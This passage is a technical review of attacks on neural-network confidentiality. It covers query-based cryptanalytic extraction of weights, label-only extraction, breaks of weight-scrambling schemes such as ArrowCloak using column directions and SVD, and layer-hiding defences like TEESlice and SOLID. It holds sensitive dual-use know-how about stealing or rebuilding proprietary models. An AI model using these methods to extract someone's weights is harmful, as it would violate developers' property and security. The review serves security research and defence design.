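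The method recovers one layer, uses it to calculate the hidden state for any input, and then treats the next layer as if it were the first. An error of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. The method therefore refines each layer before moving on, by predicting where its kinks should be and measuring how far off the predictions are.

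The table compares their results with those of two earlier attacks, Jagielski and colleagues' for one hidden layer and Rolnick and Körding's for two hidden layers. Each error is the largest in any single parameter.

| Units in hidden layers | Parameters | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: error | 2020 attack: queries | 2020 attack: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25,120 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
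| 128 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.3 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 and 10 | 210 | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 and 20 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 and 20 | 4,020 | not reported | not reported | 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Recovering the network with 100,480 parameters took less than an hour. These results assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs, and receives the network's full output. They also assume that the network computes with 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits.

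### Signs and depth

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could quickly work out on which side of its kink each unit was active only if no layer was wider than the one before. In that case, the attacker can raise and lower one unit's total while holding the others still, and the output doesn't change on the side where the unit is off. If a layer was wider than the one before, as in nearly all useful networks, they had to try every combination of sides. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and for a layer of 256 units the number has 78 digits.

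*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab et al., 2023) presents a method that removes this bottleneck. Its running time grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra unit. The paper demonstrates the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights.

That demonstration seems to have tested only the recovery of signs in the deeper layers. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), all earlier work had recovered the weights themselves in at most three layers. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues reached the same limit when they attacked a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of only 16 units each. After 36 hours, they had recovered 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

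Deeper layers are harder to recover because about half the units in a layer are off for any given input, and the attacker can't see the weights attached to an inactive unit. The attacker has to find many kinks belonging to the same deep unit, each exposing some of its weights, and combine them. *Navigating the Deep* explains that this failed beyond the third layer because the equations sometimes had too little information to determine the weights, and because the attack treated kinks from later layers as kinks in the layer under study. The paper corrects both faults and shows the improvement on a fourth layer.

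*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) relax an assumption of earlier work by describing attackers who do not know the network's architecture in advance. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on a defence that tries to train networks to resist extraction.

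### When the service returns only a label

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought that returning only the most likely label would easily stop their attack, and it did for about four years. But the inputs where the label changes form a boundary whose shape depends on the weights.

Continuing the earlier example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" when 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + y − 1 is positive and "no" otherwise. For x below 0.5, the answer changes at y = 1. For x above 0.5, it changes at y = 4 − 6x. An attacker can locate this border as precisely as needed by repeatedly halving the distance between a "yes" point and a "no" point. The border's slope changes from 0 to −6 at x = 0.5, so the yes-or-no answers reveal the same kink as the full output. They don't reveal the output's overall scale, which has no effect on the label.

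Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover equivalent networks from labels alone. The largest network had about 100,000 parameters, but none had more than four units, so nearly all the parameters must have connected those units to a very large input. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. Later that year, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented a method that they described as needing only polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time. Ito, Miura and Todo question that description in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). By August 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) had reported label-only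 experiments on a network with four hidden layers of 64 units and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

Hiding the logits therefore makes exact extraction slower and harder but doesn't rule it out for small ReLU networks.

### Curves instead of kinks

Large language models are transformers. Each of their layers has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Most of these blocks use functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU but curve smoothly where ReLU has a kink.

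An attacker can still recover a smooth unit's weights from its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. If a unit's total is 2x + 4y, its curvature is proportional to 2 × 2 = 4 in the x direction, 2 × 4 = 8 in the two directions combined, and 4 × 4 = 16 in the y direction. The ratio 4:8:16 is the same wherever the attacker measures it, and it implies that the second weight is twice the first. In a block with many units, each output mixes these patterns in different strengths, and the attacker can work out the shared patterns by comparing the mixtures.

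Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, tested whether queries can recover the weights of a feed-forward block in small image classifiers with four transformer layers and a hidden dimension of 64. They assumed that the attacker can feed any numbers directly into the block and read its output. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the relative weights of the block's 128 units with an average match of 0.92 for GELU activations and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect.

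They then used 12,000 more queries, with hidden states from ordinary pictures, to fit the block's remaining parameters. When they put the substitute into the original classifier and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 1.24 percentage points for GELU and 0.57 for SiLU. The altered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 93% and 95% of pictures, respectively. Rounding the block's outputs or adding noise to them interfered with the measurements at first, but adjusting the distance between queries largely restored the match.

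Many current language models use a gated block, in which each unit multiplies two branches, only one of which passes through SiLU or GELU. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) separated the branches by querying the block with an input and its negative. If the branches have values g and u, the unit gives SiLU(g) · u for the input and SiLU(−g) · (−u) for its negative. Because SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) equals g, the two results add up to g · u, which no longer involves SiLU.

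Shi and Fu recovered very close copies of single blocks from real language models when they ran the blocks in 64-bit arithmetic. The typical error in the block's output was below 0.001% for six blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, though these tests covered only 128 of the 1,024 outputs, with all 1,024 inputs. It was 0.5% for a complete Gemma-3-1B block of about 24 million parameters. The full attack on some of the Qwen blocks took about 28 million queries.

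### Why large language models have held out

Nobody has published an exact recovery of a large language model's inner layers from its ordinary outputs. Shi and Fu describe the step from using a block's own outputs to using those of the whole model as unsolved. Several obstacles together make it hard.

The attacks on kinks and curves need inputs that differ by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only tokens, so no prompt can be a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Replacing one token with another crosses many kinks at once. Carlini and colleagues didn't face this problem when they recovered output layers, because they could solve their equations with any sufficiently varied set of prompts.

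The methods for feed-forward blocks do not cover attention, which also multiplies hidden states together. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting and has no immediate practical implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the theory to several attention heads. One stage of its method takes about 8Hd² queries for H heads and an input of d numbers, or 4.3 billion for 32 heads and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Other stages need a finite number of queries with no fixed upper limit.

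Normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each step, adds its own curvature. Hasan and Vassilev avoided this by querying the block after normalisation. Normalisation also keeps hidden states at a similar size, but Shi and Fu's method needs both very small and very large inputs.

A model's size also makes its inner layers harder to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 30 queries per parameter on their largest network. At that rate, recovering a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 200 billion queries, even if its depth added no difficulty.

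Most language models also compute with 16-bit numbers, which hold only a few significant digits, so rounding can erase the small differences that the attacks measure. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen block in its normal 16-bit arithmetic and attacked part of it with 192 inputs, the typical error was 4.6%, and only 2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still describes the established attacks as limited to fairly small or simple networks that use high-precision arithmetic, usually 64-bit.

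### When the surrounding layers are public

Some of these obstacles disappear if the developer publishes every layer except one feed-forward block. As with a private output layer on a public model, the attacker can read the exact input to the private component, which here is the hidden state after attention and normalisation. Errors no longer build up from layer to layer, because the attacker already has the other layers. The attacker also has far fewer parameters to recover, about 9.4 million for a feed-forward block in Qwen3-0.6B compared with roughly 600 million for the whole model.

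If the complete model runs only on the developer's servers, the attacker still cannot choose the block's input freely. Prompts produce a limited set of hidden states, which will rarely include the close neighbours and exact negatives that the published methods need. The attacker also cannot see the block's output directly, because the later layers process it first. The attacker knows those layers and could try to work backwards through them from the logits, but 16-bit rounding would make the result imprecise. Neither Hasan and Vassilev nor Shi and Fu tested an attack under these conditions, and nobody else seems to have published one.

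The second stage of Hasan and Vassilev's attack is closer to what such an attacker could do, because it used hidden states from ordinary pictures. But it relied on weights they had already recovered with freely chosen inputs, so it doesn't show how well ordinary inputs would work alone. Fitting a whole block to ordinary inputs would be substitution rather than extraction.

Most of the remaining obstacles disappear if the public layers run on the attacker's own machine and pass hidden states to a locked component there. The attacker can then give the component any input and read its output directly, as both 2026 attacks assume. Low precision would still limit exact recovery. Shi and Fu did not test whether a language model still works when one of its blocks has a 4.6% error, which matters more to a repurposing attacker than the number of exact matches.

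## Layers locked in secure hardware on a user's device

Researchers have been designing locked components for phones and home computers since about 2018. Running a model on the user's device avoids the delay of contacting a server and keeps the user's data private, but exposes the model's weights to anyone who can read the device's memory. These designs rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read. Arm's TrustZone provides one in many phones, and Intel's SGX provides one in some PCs.

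### Why developers split the model

Running the whole model inside the TEE and showing the user only its answers would be safest, but TEEs have little memory. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual amount on small devices at around 16 mebibytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes about 14 gigabytes.

Most TEEs also cannot use the device's graphics processor (GPU), which does a neural network's multiplications much faster than an ordinary processor. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues ran ResNet18, a small image classifier, on a PC. It processed 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 inside the TEE. In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues reported that running language models entirely in the TEE took 112 times as long. Some recent NVIDIA server processors extend the protected area to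 the GPU, but few personal devices have anything similar.

Designers have therefore split models, keeping a small part in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU, but they disagree about which part to shield. DarkneTZ shields the last layers, while Serdab shields the first few. Magnitude shields the weights with the largest values, and SOTER shields intermediate layers chosen at random. ShadowNet scrambles the weights and then does all the heavy multiplication outside the TEE, so the TEE needs to hold only the non-linear steps and the key for unscrambling the results.

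Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as a photograph, was in the training data. They hid the last layers because these reveal the most about individual training examples, while early layers learn general features such as colours. On a development board comparable to a phone, hiding only the output layer made the attack no better than guessing, with an overhead of 3%. Hiding as many layers as the secure memory could hold raised the overhead to at most 10%. However, they did not test an attacker who uses a public model to rebuild the missing layer.

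### Five designs and a better-equipped attacker

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker that help. They reviewed 15 published systems, excluded five that did not fit their question, and sorted the other ten into the five designs above. They then tested one system of each design, using its makers' recommended settings.

The targets were image classifiers of five types, each fine-tuned from a public model on one of four datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 contain everyday objects and animals, and UTKFace contains faces, which the classifiers sorted by race. The attacker could ask the device to label a number of pictures equal to less than 1% of the training set's size (under 500 for CIFAR-10). The device returned only labels, without scores. This restriction seems realistic, since all 24 popular Android apps that the researchers checked also returned only labels.

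The attacker copied the classifier's exposed weights, filled in the missing ones from the public model, and briefly trained the resulting copy on the collected labels. The researchers measured the copy's accuracy and how often it helped the attacker tell whether a picture had been in the training data. They compared these results with those from exposing the whole model and from shielding all of it. Five other measures, including how often the copy agreed with the original, gave similar results.

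The last two columns of the table average 12 combinations of model and dataset, with full shielding set to 1.

| What the TEE shielded | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, relative | Membership inference, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 3.91 | 1.25 |
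| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Non-linear steps, with other weights scrambled (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Whole model | 19.88% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SOTER gave the best average protection against theft, but it closed only 16% of the gap between exposing the whole model and shielding all of it, and ShadowNet closed none of that gap.

The defenses did better than average in some cases. On AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier, with STL10, SOTER and ShadowNet both cut the copy's accuracy from 77% to below 38%. Magnitude cut the copy's accuracy to 14% for a larger ResNet on CIFAR-10. But a developer could not have predicted these results without running the attack. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each model's computation had to move into the TEE before theft became as hard as with full shielding. When they shielded layers starting from the last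 and working backwards, AlexNet needed 39% of its computation shielded for STL10 and 100% for CIFAR-10. The average was 82% for that design and between 91% and 95% for the other three they could adjust, so there is little reason to split the model.

Membership inference was easier to prevent. Shielding the last layers protected against it as well as shielding the whole model did, with an average of 17% of the computation in the TEE. DarkneTZ therefore seems to shield the right layers for this purpose, although shielding only the output layer was not enough.

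### Filling the gap from a public ancestor

These attacks work because most companies fine-tune a public model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the public model's weights are a good first guess at those hidden in the TEE.

Suppose the ancestor model multiplies its input by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next, so an input of 1 gives 6. A company fine-tunes it on private data, which changes the multipliers to 2.1 and 3.2 and the output to 6.72. On the user's device, a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the second layer, but an attacker can read the 2.1 from ordinary memory. Using it with the ancestor's 3 gives 6.3, which is closer to 6.72 than the ancestor's 6. The attacker then needs only a few of the device's answers to move the 3 towards 3.2.

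An attacker facing a fully shielded model also has the ancestor, but must relearn the changes to every layer from the same few hundred labels. Exposed layers help the attacker because fine-tuning has already adapted them to the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, all five designs fail because the developer trains the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then, training has changed weights throughout the model.

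### Partition before training

The proposed remedy, TEESlice, separates private weights from public ones before training instead of after. The developer takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, adds small new networks called slices between its layers, and trains only the slices on the private data. Training starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. The finished slices run in the TEE, along with the public model's non-linear steps. The GPU handles only the multiplications in the public layers, whose weights an attacker could already download.

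The numbers passing between the slices and the GPU also need protection. Otherwise, an attacker could collect a slice's inputs and outputs and try to work out its weights, as Shi and Fu did with isolated blocks of language models. The TEE therefore adds fresh random numbers to everything it sends. If a public layer multiplies by 3 and the true input is 5, the TEE might add 4 and send 9. The GPU returns 27, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 4 = 12 to get 15. The TEE or the developer calculates the 12 in advance.

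In the same tests as the other designs, copies of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made under full shielding, which closes 93% of the gap between no shielding and full shielding. Membership inference did about as well as guessing. About 5% of the computation ran in the TEE. On a PC, the protected classifiers processed 41 to 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as with the whole model in the TEE, compared with 103 to 495 for unprotected models. Most lost little accuracy, and the largest drop was from 79.9% to 76.8%, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Protection was similar in a test with the language model BART, where copies averaged 55.5% accuracy under TEESlice, 56.1% under full shielding and 81.5% with no shield.

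Reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of random numbers prepared in advance. Zhang and colleagues replied that the developer could send more when the supply ran low. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on systems that reuse old ones instead. If a system builds all its masks from a small fixed set of random patterns, the masks occupy only a few of the possible dimensions, much as a language model's logits do, and an attacker can isolate them. The attacks recovered secret orderings of weights and bypassed the checks that some systems use to detect tampered results from the GPU.

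Matching full shielding also provides only limited protection, because a fully shielded model still answers queries. Owners of a device need no account to query its model, and the developer may never see their queries. At the prototype's slowest speed of 41 images a second, a user could label 50,000 pictures, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, in about 20 minutes unless the TEE limited requests. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers with up to 30,000 labelled pictures and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. This confirms that the exposed public layers give the attacker no extra help, but both defences weaken as the attacker collects more labels.

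Developers of language models can apply the same principle by shielding adapters, the small additions that LoRA trains. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes putting every privately trained adapter in the TEE as a common defence that spends too much time moving data in and out. *AegisGuard* instead shields only the adapters that would help a thief most. This saves time but again exposes some weights trained on private data, which TEESlice was designed to avoid. Choosing what to expose may also be harder in language models. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that rules based on a layer's depth or the size of its weights suit image classifiers better, because language models spread sensitive information across many layers.

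### Scrambling the weights of language models

Many designs for language models keep the private weights outside the TEE in scrambled form, as ShadowNet does. The GPU multiplies with the scrambled weights, and the TEE uses a secret key to correct the result. The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or there is little benefit to using the GPU. Most schemes therefore scramble the weights with simple operations on the columns of each weight matrix, such as reordering them and multiplying each by a secret number.

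Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that this leaves a clue: if each column is drawn as an arrow on a graph, scaling changes its length but not its direction. In a toy example, a public ancestor has the columns (3, 4) and (5, −1), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (5.0, −0.9). The scheme swaps the fine-tuned columns, halves one and doubles the other, so the attacker sees (2.5, −0.45) and (6.2, 8.0). The arrow for (6.2, 8.0) points almost the same way as the ancestor's (3, 4), so the attacker can match the two. Shrinking it to the length of (3, 4) gives about (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the private column (3.1, 4.0).

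Real columns have hundreds of numbers, which makes the matches even clearer. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and unrelated columns score about 1, fine-tuned columns were on average 0.0006 from the columns they were tuned from and 0.80 from the next closest candidate. Wang and colleagues attacked five scrambling schemes on four models, the largest being GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker again had less than 1% of the training data. The copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, compared with 1.70 times for copies of a completely exposed model. The schemes had looked secure in earlier tests because the attackers in those tests trained directly on the scrambled weights, which works worse than ignoring them.

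Wang and colleagues then proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret column to each. In their tests, the copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, and the model ran 2.8 times as fast as it did entirely inside the TEE. They also argued that undoing the scrambling amounts to solving learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

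Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak a year later without querying the protected model. Suppose each column has three numbers and the secret column is (0, 0, 1). The masks then change only the third number in each column, so an attacker can ignore it and match columns on the first two. A real secret column affects all the numbers, but every mask is a multiple of it, so it is the strongest pattern in the scrambled matrix. The attacker can find it with the singular value decomposition that Carlini and colleagues used on logits.

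Liu and colleagues recovered at least 99.9% of the column order in each of six tests. Their copies of three classifiers matched the originals' answers 94% to 99.5% of the time, and the attack on BERT took about 12 seconds. They also found that the cryptographic argument for ArrowCloak's security ran in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem.

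Using more secret columns improves protection but requires more arithmetic in the TEE. With 512 secret columns on BERT, whose columns have 768 numbers, the copy agreed with the original on 48% of sentences in a two-way task, no better than guessing. But the TEE's corrections then took about as much arithmetic as doing the protected multiplications inside it. With 256 secret columns, the corrections took half as much arithmetic and agreement was 74%.

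Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, traced the weakness to a whole family of designs. They showed that the scrambling in seven published systems, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, fits one formula:

scrambled weights = (W + S + L) · D · Π

Here W is the private matrix, S changes a few of its entries, L adds masks built from a few secret columns, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. None of these operations hides the columns' directions completely. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies despite the earlier defences. Some of those defences change their keys regularly to frustrate attackers, but this lets Collapse compare several scrambled versions of the same weights and separate the masks from what stays the same.

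The LoRO paper had reported that attackers' copies were slightly less accurate than under full shielding, and that the protected model took only 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one. The accuracy result covers only the attacks that LoRO's designers tried. Zhou and colleagues propose two further scrambling operations that defeat Collapse in their tests, but they did not test an attack adapted to the new operations and do not claim that the design is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the best attack known when it appeared. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal, describes existing scrambling schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure.

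### From theft to repurposing

Most of this research measures how well an attacker can copy a model's existing skill or learn about its training data. Membership inference matters to the people whose data the developer used, but it doesn't help anyone repurpose the model. Theft matters more because someone with a working copy outside the TEE can retrain it as freely as an open model. A design that fails to prevent theft therefore gives little protection against repurposing.

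A design that prevents theft may still allow repurposing, because the attacker may not need the hidden part. Shielding an image classifier's last layer, for example, hardly hinders someone who would replace that layer anyway. With TEESlice, the attacker can retrain the public model. None of these studies had an attacker retrain the exposed part for a task the developer wanted to prevent, so they do not show how much harder shielding would make repurposing.

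These designs come closest to preventing misuse by controlling who can run a model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, lists TransLinkGuard as a defence against unauthorised access as well as theft, because the scrambled model works only with the help of its TEE. But TransLinkGuard was one of the five schemes that Wang and colleagues broke in *Game of Arrows*. Their copy of GPT2-XL was as accurate as one made from the unprotected model.

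Partition before training could be more useful to a developer who wants to withhold a particular ability. If only the shielded slices learn it, the exposed weights contain nothing for an attacker to restore, whereas Chameleon's released layers could still generate pictures. This works only for an ability that the public model lacks and that outsiders cannot easily teach it. The method would be a poor way to add safety training, since an attacker could run the public model without the slices.

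All these designs also depend on the hardware being secure. Zhang, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer a TEE's secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. But researchers have demonstrated such attacks on shielded models, and an attacker who could read the slices this way would not need to rebuild them.

Developers who train their own models from scratch may be better protected than these results suggest. Without a public ancestor model, an attacker has nothing to substitute for the locked layers and no columns to compare, and Wang and colleagues accept that simple scrambling may then be good enough. But a developer who has published a base model has given attackers the ancestor of every version fine-tuned from it.

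## Language models with a few hidden layers: which ones to hide

Designers of locked components have mostly tested them on image classifiers, and they disagree about which layers to lock. In *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of layers in a language model that a developer could hide and still protect the model as well as hiding every layer would. They concluded that hiding the bottom one or two layers, those closest to the input, is enough.

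They call a model with some hidden and some public layers "semi-open". In their first version, the hidden layers ran on the developer's servers and customers downloaded the rest. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2025), they moved the hidden layers into secure hardware on the customer's premises so that customers with sensitive data would not have to send it out. They named this method SOLID.

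### Training a replacement

The attacker in these studies knows the model's architecture and has the weights of every public layer. The attacker also sees the hidden layers' output, because the public layers run on the customer's machine and take that output as input.

The attacker collects the complete model's answers to many prompts, replaces the withheld layers with randomly initialized ones, and trains the result in one of three ways. The attacker can train the whole model, including the public layers, to reproduce the answers, or freeze the public layers and train only the replacement layers. The third method trains the replacement layers separately, without the final answers, to produce the same hidden states as the original layers when given the same inputs.

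Huang and colleagues measure success by the distillation ratio:

distillation ratio = replica's test score / original model's test score

Llama2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, scored 63.09 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A replica trained with the bottom two layers missing scored 23.22, or 36.8% of the original model's score.

That figure makes the replica look better than it was. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, a ratio of 39.6%. The same applies to the average over all 16 tests, which also cover reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, coding and maths. A replica of Llama2-70B that guessed on every multiple-choice and yes-or-no test and scored zero on the rest would have an average ratio of about 23%.

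### The bottom two layers or the top two

The researchers tested five models, from Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion parameters to Llama2-70B, and compared SOLID with three other arrangements. One hides everything, and another, SAP-DP, publishes the first six layers, hides the rest and adds noise to the logits. The third hides only the last layer, as DarkneTZ does. The table gives the average distillation ratio for four of the models when the attacker trained the whole replica.

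| Hidden part | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom one or two layers (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All but the first six layers (SAP-DP) | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| All layers | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |

SOLID hid one layer of the two 7-billion-parameter models and two layers of the others, never more than about 7% of a model. The other two ways of training the replacement made little difference. With either one, the average on Llama2-70B was about 22% against SOLID and above 77% against DarkneTZ.

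SOLID hid two layers of Llama2-70B and DarkneTZ hid only one. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison between hiding the first two layers and hiding the last two.

| Test | Original | Bottom two hidden | Top two hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.09 | 23.22 | 63.61 | 23.01 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.70 | 37.92 | 84.95 | 43.30 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.47 | 0.00 | 52.67 | 0.00 |
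| GSM8K (maths) | 53.15 | 0.01 | 27.75 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 25.00 | 0.00 | 13.41 | 0.00 |
| Average distillation ratio | 100% | 21.73% | 74.94% | 22.55% |

With the top two layers hidden, the attacker's replica scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU, perhaps because half of the attacker's training examples came from MMLU's practice questions. But it lost about half of the original's ability in maths and coding, so hiding those layers gave some protection. With the bottom two layers hidden instead, the replica's test scores were indistinguishable from guessing.

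The choice of which layers to hide hardly affected customers who wanted to fine-tune the public ones. After fine-tuning for maths, the model scored 62.40 with the bottom two layers hidden, 62.53 with the top two hidden and 64.06 with every layer public. For coding, the scores in the same order were 43.99, 42.36 and 44.58. For a developer whose only worry is copying, these results clearly favour hiding the bottom layers.

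### Where the protection runs out

Huang and colleagues hid one layer at a time and repeated the attack to find out how far up the model the protection extends. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, numbered here from 0 at the bottom. The table shows the replica's mean score over all the tests.

| Hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.4 | 60.6 |
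| Any one even-numbered layer from 0 to 14 | 15.2 to 16.4 | 15.8 to 17.1 |
| 16 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| 24 | 35.4 | 25.5 |
| 28 | 41.3 | 29.5 |
| 30 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| All | 16.2 | 15.8 |

Hiding any single layer in the lower half of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B defeated this attacker. Hiding higher layers gave gradually less protection in Llama2-7B, while in Mistral-7B the protection held until about three-quarters of the way up. Phi-2 also has 32 layers, but only hiding the first two protected it. The replica averaged 17.2 when the researchers hid those two layers and 33.0 when they hid the next two, compared with 59.0 for the original model. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule learned from one model will hold for another with the same number of layers.

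Hiding part of a layer was much less effective than hiding all of it. In Llama2-7B, hiding one attention matrix in the first layer (0.25% of the model) left the replica with a mean score of 43.7. Hiding all four attention matrices reduced the score to 29.0, and hiding the whole layer (about 3% of the model) reduced it to 15.2. The replica lost maths sooner than other skills. It already scored zero on GSM8K when only the attention matrices were hidden, although it could still answer many commonsense questions.

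### A theorem about averaging

The researchers support these results with a theorem about a simplified network in which each layer adds a weighted average of all the tokens' hidden states to each token's own hidden state.

Suppose two tokens have hidden states of one number each, 3 and 1. Each token's average gives three-quarters of the weight to the token itself and a quarter to the other token, so the averages are 2.5 and 1.5. Adding them to the old values gives 5.5 and 2.5. The mean, which is the part the two values share, has doubled from 2 to 4, while their distance from it has grown only from 1 to 1.5.

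After ten such layers, the values are about 2,106 and 1,990. After 80 layers, each differs from their mean by less than a ten-billionth of that mean. Once the hidden states are rescaled to a standard length, they are practically the same for every token. Hidden states with more entries also all end up pointing in a single direction. Such a model can't predict text, because its output no longer depends on the input token.

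In general, the shared part doubles at each layer, and the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the weights may be. Let α be the hidden layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth. According to the theorem, there is a transition at

α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

If the hidden layer lies below the transition point, almost any replacement leads to collapse as the number of layers goes to infinity. Above that point, some networks avoid collapse no matter what replaces the hidden layer. In the toy example, β is 0.5, which puts the transition 41.5% of the way up the network.

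The researchers interpret this as an error in an early layer carrying through all the later ones until the output is useless. But real models have a few dozen layers rather than infinitely many. Their layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which the simplified layers lack, and these blocks can restore differences that averaging reduces.

A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't depend on the replacement being wrong. Both growth rates hold for any weights below the size limit, including the original ones, so they imply that the original network would collapse too. The hidden layer's position matters only because the proof counts the doubling in the layers above it but not in those below. Trained language models don't collapse like this, so the theorem can't explain why a wrong early layer does more harm than the right one.

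A simpler explanation may be enough. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state it receives. A bad layer near the top disturbs a hidden state that is almost finished, and few layers remain to process the error. A bad layer at the bottom gives every later layer an input unlike those it received in training. This explanation fits the measurements for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, but it doesn't obviously account for the sudden change in Phi-2. It also doesn't imply anything about how hard a bad bottom layer is to repair.

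### Predicting protection without running the attack

Testing every set of hidden layers would require training a replica for each. SOLID instead uses a score called distillation difficulty. The developer fills the hidden layers with random weights, runs the model on about 1,500 examples and records the average error before any training. A high score is supposed to mean that the attack will fail. SOLID uses the score to choose the smallest set of bottom layers that should protect about as well as hiding everything.

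The score predicted the attack's results well in the four smaller of the five main models. Its correlation with the average distillation ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 would mean that the ratio fell in exact proportion as the score rose. For Llama2-7B, the score was 11.1 with the first layer hidden, 10.4 with layer 16 and 3.1 with layer 30.

However, the score has a ceiling. A model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens has an error of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000) by the usual measure. A score near 11 therefore means that the random layers have completely destroyed the model's predictions. The developer can use the score to judge how much damage the missing layers cause, but not how much training would repair it.

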